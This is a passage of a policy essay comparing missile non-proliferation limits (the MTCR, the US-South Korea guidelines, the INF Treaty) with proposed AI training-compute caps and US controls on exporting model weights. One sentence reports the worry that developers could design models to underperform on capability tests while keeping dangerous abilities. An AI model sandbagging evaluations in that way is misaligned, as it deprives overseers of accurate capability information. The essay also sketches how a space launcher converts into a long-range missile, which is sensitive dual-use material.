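Sources disagree on when the United States and South Korea first revised their missile guidelines. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) gives 1997, while Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* and the Carnegie Endowment give 2001. The later date is more likely, because NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* reports that South Korea joined the regime in 2001 as a condition of the revised guidelines. The date can't be checked against the guidelines, because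 the two governments had still not published them when they abolished the limits.

The 2001 revision of the guidelines raised South Korea's limit to the regime's own numbers, 300 km and 500 kg. The regime used these numbers only to define which missiles its partners should not export, but the guidelines also made them the limit on what South Korea could build for itself. A change to the guidelines in 2012 let South Korea develop 800 km missiles, which broke none of the regime's rules even though the country was by then a full partner. Asia Business Daily calls the guidelines humiliating and discriminatory because the regime fully permitted others to develop their own missiles.

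The guidelines were relaxed mainly because they did not bind North Korea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, South Korea wanted longer-range missiles than the North did in 1979, when North Korea had not yet flight-tested its first Scud. By 2012 South Korean officials wanted to be able to hit any target in the North from bases far from the border. They asked for a range of 1,000 km and got 800 km, enough to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu.

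Removing the payload limit from the guidelines in 2017 also weakened their range limit, because a missile can fly farther with a lighter warhead. South Korea's Hyunmoo-4, first tested in 2020, is thought to carry 2,000 kg over 800 km. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that with half that load it would be a medium-range missile, which by the American definition flies at least 1,000 km. South Korea could therefore stay within the 800 km limit while building a missile that could exceed it with a lighter warhead.

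The 2020 change applied to satellite rockets. Kim Hyun-chong, South Korea's deputy national security adviser, compared launching a small satellite on a liquid-fuel rocket to delivering a bowl of noodles in a 10-ton truck. When the last limits ended a year later, the prime minister celebrated "missile sovereignty". The defence ministry soon announced plans for stronger, longer-range missiles, as NK News' *New South Korean missiles will be stronger, more precise and fly longer* reported.

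The guidelines probably lasted so long because South Korea relied on the United States for missile technology and for its defence. No country has comparable influence over the United States or China, the states that a training limit would most need to restrain.

### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed as equals not to possess, build or test ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The ban included missiles with conventional warheads. Both sides destroyed their existing missiles in this range, under verification that Speier called intrusive and complex. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty bound Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

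According to Speier, the treaty covered a narrower set of missiles than the regime does. The regime's licensing officials consider what a missile can do, while the treaty covered a ballistic missile only if its owner had tested it to a range within the forbidden band. The treaty also left out space launchers and missiles launched from ships or aircraft. These omissions mattered less between two superpowers mainly concerned with each other's deployed nuclear forces than they would have in a treaty meant to stop missiles from spreading.

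The treaty ended in 2019, after the Trump administration withdrew. The official reason was a Russian missile that the administration said broke the rules, which Russia denied. China had never been a party, and the Carnegie Endowment describes it as continuing to expand a large arsenal of conventional and dual-capable missiles. The end of the treaty allowed the United States to consider putting short- and intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and China's missiles probably made the decision to withdraw easier.

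Both limits lasted for decades, and both ended after a government concluded that a rival was acquiring the weapons it had given up. The same pressure would act on a training limit, perhaps much faster, because a new missile takes years to develop, while a developer with enough chips can complete a very large training run in months.

### The American rule on exporting model weights

The nearest AI equivalent of the regime, a set of American export controls, restricted transfers but not development at home. Multilateral export-control lists have no clear entries for AI models, according to SIPRI, and they generally exempt software that is already public. The United States acted on its own in January 2025, days before President Biden left office, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*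 describes as the first controls on AI model weights.

Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an exporter needed a licence to send the privately held weights of the most advanced AI models to any user in any country. BIS justified the worldwide scope by the risk of theft, since a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere at once. The threshold was initially 10^26 training operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Officials were to presume denial of licence applications, as the regime's partners do for large rockets. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, notes an exception for companies with headquarters in 18 friendly countries and territories, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could receive the weights without a licence if they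 met certain conditions. The regime has no such exception for its partners.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If a developer had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the rule would no longer have covered closed models trained with 2 × 10^26. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". The missile regime's thresholds do not adjust in this way.

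An American company could train a model of any size at home. It could also sell access to the model abroad, because the rule put no new restrictions on services that run the model on the company's own computers and send customers only its answers. This resembles Russia's idea of offering satellite launches in place of rockets. BIS listed American technological leadership among its aims, so it had no reason to slow American developers. The rule did cover some training by foreigners. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* amended the export regulations to tell cloud companies that it was a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model above the threshold.

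On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. India and Pakistan made objections similar to the second complaint about the missile regime. A single government had made the rule, so a new administration could drop it without consulting anyone, whereas a partner that wants to change the missile regime's texts has to persuade 34 others.

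The controls on weights took longer to end formally. After the announcement, Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observed that BIS had not specifically addressed them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS rescinded them on 19 November 2026, when a replacement rule took effect. The new rule concerns chips and the data centres that use them, including those that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It removed model weights from the American control list and put no other control on them.

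## Can training compute do for AI what range and payload do for missiles?

The American rule on model weights used 10^26 training operations to identify which exports officials should refuse, much as the missile regime uses 500 kg and 300 km. A ban on large training runs would depend more heavily on its limit, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop, even if its model was harmless and regardless of its intended use. The limit would therefore need to separate dangerous models from safe ones about as well as range and payload did for missiles in 1987, and to keep doing so for years.

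### Counting the operations

One way to count training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of this. A thousand H100s then complete 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, at which rate this run would cost about $1.25 million.

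A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design. In the usual kind of language model, training on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 50 billion × 3.3 trillion operations, again about 10^24. The developer chooses both figures in advance, so it knows before it starts whether the run will exceed a limit. Heim recommends this method and thinks that small errors hardly matter, because each generation of models uses about ten times as much compute as the last. They would matter more under a ban, where a run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations might be illegal and one of 0.9 × 10^24 legal.

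Governments also have to agree on which operations count. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim would count only pre-training, because companies adjust the same model many times for different customers. The EU's AI Act counts all the computing a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

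The number of bits in each number matters too. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a careless definition of training compute would let a developer change its total by changing its number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts in full, and a 32-bit one presumably counts double. The regime's definitions of range and payload serve a similar purpose, and its partners took fifteen years to agree on them.

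### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that ban

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, monitor incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold, and required companies above it to notify the government and share their safety test results until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

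Officials appear to have based these figures on the models that existed at the time. According to Heim, European officials judged that models like GPT-4 already deserved scrutiny, while American officials judged that no existing model was yet a significant concern. When he wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had crossed 10^26.

A compute threshold that only triggers further review doesn't have to be very accurate. Heim describes it as an easy first filter, after which officials test the model and decide what to require of its developer. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a ban would stop the model from being trained, so testing couldn't correct the mistake. Heim has reservations about using compute as the only measure even for lighter rules, so his arguments for thresholds give limited support to a ban.

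Proposals for bans appeared soon after the laws. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft text for a global moratorium, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pistillo and colleagues list others from the same year, including Miotti and Wasil's proposed moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and a suggestion by The Future Society, a non-profit, to prohibit development above 10^26. Pistillo and colleagues opposed even a trigger set far below the frontier, because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks and more than 200 models already exceeded 10^23.

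| Rule or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluation, incident monitoring and security duties |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Biden executive order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice to the government and shared test results |
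| The Future Society's proposal | 10^26 | Prohibition |
| Miotti and Wasil's proposal | 10^24 | Moratorium |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training of older models | Prohibition, with some exceptions |

### How the draft agreement arrives at 10^24

Scher and colleagues work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They think there is an unacceptable risk that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, give officials access to its data, and get approval from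 both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

The draft's two main thresholds resemble the regime's two categories, with refusal above the upper one and case-by-case review below it. The coalition could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, much as the regime's partners may approve a Category I export in rare cases. The draft also has an equivalent of the regime's "regardless of their purpose", since the coalition would assume that any unauthorised run above the limits was meant to create superintelligence.

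The Pentagon's working group based the missile limits on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and the size of the Korean theatre. The equivalent for AI would be to start with a dangerous ability, such as conducting AI research without human help, and work back to the compute needed to produce it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute set its thresholds another way because nobody knows how much compute would produce such an ability.

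The best available tools are scaling laws, formulas that companies use to predict a large model's performance from small experiments. They relate compute to how well the model predicts text, but that doesn't show whether the model can design a pathogen or improve its own training. They also assume that training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

The team therefore started from existing models and chose a threshold below the compute used to train them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. The team thought that neither these near-frontier models nor the frontier models of the time were yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it. It chose a lower threshold because it expected that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that by then the same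 amount of compute would produce more capable models. It also thought that AI companies might be close to some dangerous capabilities, and compared their position to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

The lower line is 10^22 FLOP for practical reasons. The draft lets anyone operate up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on fairly optimistic assumptions, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would rarely cross the line by accident. The same chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

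The paper calls 10^24 a gamble that this much compute, used with the methods available when the agreement begins, cannot produce superintelligence. It argues mostly from the danger of setting the limit too high, which is a reasonable case for a low number but doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The Livermore estimate at least gave the Pentagon a range of 450 to 1,000 kg to choose from, and a sceptical ally could have asked its own weapons designers to check it. There is no comparable estimate to show a government that wanted a training limit of 10^25.

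Scher and colleagues cite three arms control precedents for numerical caps. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ones. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. The last two show that governments have sometimes accepted limits below what they already had. The naval treaty is probably the closest parallel, because displacement, like compute, measures what goes into the product. A shipyard with better engines and armour could build a stronger warship of the same weight.

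### What compute measures well

Heim compared training compute with other quantities that a regulator might use. The number of parameters is easy to count, but a developer can remove some of them after training. The size of the training dataset doesn't reflect its quality, which nobody can measure objectively. The number of people a model affects is unknown before its release. Heim rated compute high on ease of measurement, outside verification and difficulty of circumvention, and medium to high on its relationship to risk.

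An AI developer would find it hard to get below a compute limit without giving something up. A missile seller, by contrast, can call a 432 km missile a 257 km one without changing any part of it. A developer that cuts its compute but keeps the same methods ends up with a weaker model, and companies already have strong commercial reasons not to waste compute. If officials can monitor the chips, they can also check the developer's compute total against the hardware without seeing its trade secrets.

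A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Heim, who was considering thresholds slightly above the largest existing models, doubted this would work, because a model well beyond the frontier would require more than ten providers with enough capacity, and the developer would have to avoid detection at all of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP, however, needs only about 100 H100s from each of ten providers for a month, which is a fairly ordinary order. The draft agreement's limit on unmonitored clusters makes this harder, since the developer would have to spread a thousand chips over at least 63 sites. The draft also treats chips in different places as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together.

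Compute also tracks capability reasonably well when developers use similar methods. If two competent developers train models in the same year with similar data, and one uses a hundred times as much compute, its model will nearly always be better. Compute is much weaker evidence of relative capability when the models were trained several years apart.

### What a fixed number of operations buys

Developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given performance by designing better models, choosing better data and wasting fewer operations. The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which other writers usually round to three. The 95 per cent confidence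 interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times.

Some other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open-weight models.

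Comparing recent models by their test scores gives much higher figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels, and estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought this too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions leak into training data. The same commenter thought a factor of three a year too low, because estimates based on pre-training leave out gains from post-training.

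In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI similarly finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It warns that some estimates would shift by close to a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. All of these estimates imply that the capability allowed by a fixed compute limit would rise quickly. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start of an agreement to match a 10^24 FLOP run carried out one, two and three years later. The last column gives the limit that would hold capability at its original level.

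| Gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Equivalent limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

If training efficiency triples each year, a legal run in the third year would be equivalent to one using slightly more compute than GPT-4's. If it improves sixfold each year, the run would be equivalent to one above the 10^26 operations at which California and New York impose duties. The bottom row is probably unrealistic. Its method measures how little compute developers need to match a level that somebody else has already reached, and 4.1 × 10^27 operations is probably more than anyone had used by the end of 2025.

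The drift has already affected the draft, which compared its limit with models from August 2025. If the draft is right that training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in October 2026 is worth about 3.6 × 10^24 in August 2025 terms, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3. A limit meant to fall just short of V3 would now allow a model of about the same strength.

Efficiency may not improve smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A limit on training compute might therefore work for some years and then suddenly stop working.

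The same work found much smaller gains in very small models. At 10^16 FLOP, methods improved perhaps twentyfold in a decade, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. This suggests that a low limit would become outdated more slowly than a high one, but 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times the compute used in those experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a related reason for optimism, finding that some improvements help only at large scale. Researchers might discover these more slowly if nobody could do large runs, though they would keep the ones they had already found.

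The missile limits do not drift in this way because they measure what a missile can do. Compute is more like the weight of a missile's propellant. Suppose the regime had limited propellant to 4,000 kg, and the full-size missile described earlier, which carries 500 kg for 432 km, got a better engine that raised its specific impulse from 240 to 300 seconds. By the same formula, it would fly about 813 km on the same propellant and stay within the limit. Under the regime's actual rule, the extra range would count. Lighter warheads have loosened the missile limits too, but a state has to make that progress largely by itself and in secret, whereas AI developers publish many of their improvements for anyone to use.

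### Ways to stay under the limit

According to outside estimates, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February, but GPT-5 was the stronger model. The usual explanation is that OpenAI did more reinforcement learning on a smaller pre-trained model. A training compute limit set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

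Heim estimated in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, and Pistillo and colleagues put the upper end at 30. On those figures, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one that had used between 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. The highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains already include some of these improvements, so multiplying the two effects would partly double-count them. Heim advised leaving a safety margin when choosing a threshold.

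The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to existing models. But 10^23 FLOP is about 3 per cent of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3, while Heim put typical post-training in 2024 at about 1 per cent. A developer could therefore still give V3 roughly three times the usual amount of post-training compute, although it would need the inspectors' approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP.

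Distillation is another way to save training compute. A developer has a strong model produce many answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute spent on producing the answers does not seem to count, though it does under the AI Act. The draft's list of approved techniques partly addresses this by covering ways of generating data, but developers have to follow the list only above 10^22 FLOP. The draft also lets people keep using models that predate it, so strong models would remain available to distill from.

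A developer can also spend more compute each time it uses the model, for example by having it reason longer before answering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a developer restricted to a tenth of the training compute could compensate by spending three to ten times more on each answer. Developers could then trade training compute against running compute, just as missile designers trade range against payload, but a training limit covers only one of the two. Scher and colleagues chose to control only training because controls on running models would be more intrusive.

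Some evasions exploit a rule's wording. The Biden order set its lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Heim pointed out that a developer could add other data until the biological data no longer made up the main part. He suggested counting the compute of any run that included biological data, which would close the loophole but might also catch general models trained on a few gene sequences.

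### Could a better rule repair the number?

The regime prevents many evasions because its limits apply to what a missile is "capable of", whatever its seller says about it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw amount of training compute for the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a limit of 10^24 would forbid the run.

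Heim argued against using effective compute in regulation. Officials would have to choose a measure of performance, then decide whether to apply it before or after post-training. They could measure a new method's efficiency only by training models with it, and they would need access to the developer's most valuable secrets. AI has no counterpart to the rocket equation, so two governments could examine the same run and disagree about whether it was legal.

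Officials could apply a "capable of" rule to the hardware more easily. A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 useful operations in a month, whatever their stated purpose. The draft already treats clusters this way by requiring monitoring of those with more than sixteen H100s. This rule is nearly as clear as the missile limits, but it would be impractical as a ban because the same chips run existing models for ordinary customers.

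Limits on what a model can do would remove the problem of drift. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer such limits in principle but, like Belfield, objects that the tests would come only after training, when it might be too late. Heim adds that companies could design models to do badly on simple tests while keeping the abilities those tests were meant to detect. A capability limit would probably work like the regime's intent test, which covers dangers outside the range and payload limits but depends on each government's reading of the evidence.

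*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has a more promising proposal, which keeps compute as the limit and uses tests to decide when to change it. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. For example, if a run of 10^24 FLOP produced a certain score in the first year and a run of 2 × 10^23 matched it two years later, the panel would cut the limit to a fifth. Developers would still have a single compute limit to follow. However, the panel would see only the models that developers declared, and a government with a secret training method would have a strong reason to keep it out of the tests. The band of monitored runs in Scher and colleagues' draft would help, since inspectors would see the training code and could test the results.

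Alternatively, an agreement could lower the limit on a fixed timetable, such as by two-thirds every year. Everyone would know the limits in advance, and nobody would have to agree on the tests. But estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about 3 to 60 times, and a sudden advance could overtake any timetable. Heim also questions whether thresholds should always fall as efficiency rises, because society may become better at handling models of a given strength. That is a good reason not to lower a reporting threshold, but a weaker reason not to lower the limit in a ban meant to prevent human extinction, where a mistake could not be corrected.

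The timetable would soon conflict with the limit on clusters. After three years of threefold annual gains, the equivalent limit is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in about 27 days. Anyone with such a cluster could then carry out a prohibited run unmonitored, unless the limit on clusters fell as well. Lowering that limit by the same factor of 27 would put it below one chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise concludes that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

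For this reason Scher and colleagues propose to slow the drift. Their agreement would prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient, and developers could use only approved techniques in monitored runs. If this worked, 10^24 FLOP would keep roughly the same meaning for as long as the ban lasted. The ban would also replace a limit that officials can calculate with a judgement about which research is too dangerous. Officials would have to apply that judgement across a field where, by the paper's estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the gains, the ban would have to cover data preparation as well as model design.

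Of these remedies, a limit that experts revise after regular tests would probably lose the least clarity, because anyone could still look up the current number. But governments would have to accept a new number every year or two, and a developer could find that a run it was planning had become illegal. A training limit that changed so often would have little chance of becoming a general standard the way the missile limits did.

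## Why are civilian space rockets controlled like missiles?

A ban on large training runs would stop harmless AI models as well as dangerous ones. The founders of the missile regime faced a similar problem with space launchers in the mid-1980s. Many governments wanted launchers to put satellites into orbit, but a rocket that can do that can also carry a warhead a very long way. The founders therefore applied the same presumption of denial to exports of launchers and missiles. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) describes launcher exports as one of the most heated disputes in the regime's first decade, both among the partners and between them and outsiders.

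### What a launcher and a missile have in common

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Three American launchers, Titan, Atlas and Delta, also evolved from ballistic missiles, according to *Space Launch Vehicle Export Policy* (Shearer 1997), an essay from the US National War College. President Kennedy said the only difference between the rocket that carried John Glenn into orbit and the ones threatening the Soviet Union was "attitude", which is also the engineering term for the direction in which a rocket points, according to *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (Sokolski 1993).

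| Part | In a launcher | In a long-range missile | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and engines | Bring a satellite to about 7.7 km per second | Bring a warhead to about 7.2 km per second for a range of 10,000 km | Nearly everything |
| Guidance | Steers the satellite into the right orbit | Steers the warhead towards a point on the ground | Enough to hit a city |
| Factory | Makes stages, engines and guidance sets | Makes the same things | Nearly everything |
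| Front end | A satellite under a light cover | A warhead in a heat-resistant re-entry vehicle | Very little |
| Fuel | Sometimes an extremely cold liquid that crews load just before launch | Preferably solid, or a liquid that keeps in the tank | Depends on the launcher |
| Launch site | A fixed pad, with long preparation | A silo, submarine or truck, ready at short notice | Very little |

A space launcher reaches a higher speed than a missile needs, so it can carry a heavier load when used as a missile. For example, an imaginary two-stage launcher might carry a 100 kg satellite. Its first stage has 11,200 kg of propellant, 1,000 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,500 metres per second. Its second stage has 800 kg of propellant, 100 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,800 metres per second. By the rocket equation, the first stage adds 4,718 metres per second and the second adds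 4,506. If gravity and air resistance reduce the total by 1,500, the satellite ends up at 7,724 metres per second, about the speed needed for a low orbit.

The satellite weighs little more than a large man. Replacing it with a warhead that weighs 500 kg, including its heat shield, cuts the speed gains to 4,337 and 2,372 metres per second, which leaves 5,209 after the same losses. The warhead can't stay in orbit at that speed, but allowing for the curve of the Earth, it flies about 3,600 km, twelve times the regime's range limit.

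Turning a space launcher into a missile requires a new front end. Thomas Mahnken and Janne Nolan, two American security scholars, describe the conversion in a chapter of Hayes's *Space Power Interests* (1996). The builder needs a warhead of roughly 500 to 1,000 kg, which they consider easy to make for chemical or biological weapons and much harder for nuclear ones. The builder also needs a re-entry vehicle with a heat shield. They think a developing country could make the shield from fibre and resin, using published designs and commercial materials, and that it would add only 75 to 100 pounds (34 to 45 kg). Some sounding rockets, which carry experiments briefly into space, already have heat shields to bring them back. Most launchers already have guidance good enough to hit a large city, and commercial navigation equipment can keep the error to about 10 km, even at intercontinental range.

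The choice of fuel affects a rocket's military usefulness more than its ability to carry a warhead. Some launchers burn liquid hydrogen, which boils at minus 253 degrees Celsius, so it can't be stored in a missile for months. But the first Soviet and American intercontinental missiles used liquid oxygen, which also has to be loaded shortly before launch. Such cold propellants make a missile slow to fire and easy to destroy on the ground, but a government that only wants to threaten a distant city may accept those drawbacks. Mahnken and Nolan think a few liquid-fuelled missiles would be enough for some states, while a force that could survive an attack would need solid fuel, mobile or hardened launchers and much more money.

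### How useful is a launcher to a missile builder?

Estimates of how hard it is to convert a launcher into a missile vary widely. Sokolski, who worked on non-proliferation at the Pentagon, wrote that engineers could reprogramme a launcher for an attack "in a matter of hours". Mahnken and Nolan thought that any state able to build a launcher could turn it into a long-range missile fairly quickly and without enormous effort. By contrast, Bowen quotes an American intelligence estimate from the mid-1990s that the conversion would be about as hard as developing an intercontinental missile domestically.

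That estimate was controversial because it also predicted that no new country would threaten the American mainland with missiles for 15 years, and Republicans in Congress wanted to build missile defences. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 1996 that the estimate presented its critical assumptions as fact-based judgments. An outside panel under Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, found no sign of political interference but thought the estimate relied too much on the regime to keep technology away from hostile states.

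The estimates differ partly because they count different work. Sokolski's estimate of hours covers only changing the flight path, so it applies only to a state that has already built a warhead and a re-entry vehicle and fitted them to the rocket. The intelligence agencies apparently counted all of the work. A space programme won't give a state a nuclear warhead light enough to fly, however good its rockets are. But if the state already has the warhead, a launcher saves it most of the remaining work.

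India developed long-range missiles by way of space launchers, but most other states that have such missiles started from missiles. Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, traces North Korea's programme to Soviet Scuds that it got from Egypt and copied, and says that Pakistan's revived in the early 1990s after China sold it missiles and the means to make them. This doesn't prove that the regime's founders worried too much about launchers, since they were blocking that route at the time. Brian Chow, whose 1993 study for the RAND Corporation Shearer quotes, suggested that building the launcher first might be the best tactic for a government that wanted missiles, because other countries would be more willing to help.

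### Eighteen months of argument

Not all of the seven founding governments wanted to control launchers. Reagan had directed American officials in 1982 to treat civilian rocket technology as strictly as military technology, but according to Bowen the United States took about 18 months to persuade the other six. They would have to extend their export controls from weapons to goods with civilian uses and block more of their own companies' sales. They also risked offending developing countries and disrupting joint space projects. Speier says all seven eventually "yielded to the laws of physics", after considering whether blocking peaceful rockets would reduce support for the regime.

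The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* are "not designed to impede national space programs" unless the programmes could help to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Chow pointed out that this is hard to rule out for any programme that builds launchers. The promise therefore protects satellites, ground stations and scientific instruments far better than it protects rockets. The partners narrowed it slightly in 1993 by extending the condition from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) finds no general exception for sales of dual-use goods to civilian space programmes, only limited technical exceptions for particular items.

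Governments that wanted to export rockets could still cite the space clause in their defence. France had a liberal policy on launcher exports and argued that the regime shouldn't block sales to projects that France considered peaceful. According to Mahnken and Nolan, France also regarded a missile as nuclear-capable only if the buyer had an active nuclear weapons programme, whereas the United States looked only at range and payload.

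European countries that were already building rockets together were in a much better position. The United States accepted the rules "subject to its international treaty obligations" in its *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993). Shearer lists three exceptions to the American and allied policy against helping foreign launchers: rockets for NATO, launchers for the European Space Agency, and a scientific programme in which NASA and Italy used the small American Scout launcher. Speier explains that the treaties behind NATO, the European Space Agency and the European Community might oblige their members to share rocket technology, so from 1989 the founders tried to bring every member of those bodies into the regime. The Europeans could keep building the Ariane launcher together, but they were expected to refuse the same rocket stages to Brazil.

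### India and the cryogenic engine

India is the best example of what the regime's founders feared. Its first launcher, the SLV-3, followed the design of the American Scout and put a satellite into orbit in July 1980. Ozga lists the launch among the events that alarmed Washington. In 1989 India tested the Agni, a ballistic missile with a first stage derived from the SLV-3. Bowen gives its projected range as 2,500 km. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam called the Agni a symbol of self-reliance and said that being a weapon was the least of its roles. But India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and its neighbours could hardly ignore the missile's range.

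By then the regime could no longer take away what India knew about solid-fuel rockets, so the dispute moved to cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. India wanted them to lift communications satellites towards an orbit 36,000 km up. The Bush administration persuaded France not to sell India rocket engine technology. In late 1990, five months after the Soviet Union had promised to follow the Guidelines, its space officials agreed to supply India with the engines and the technology for making them.

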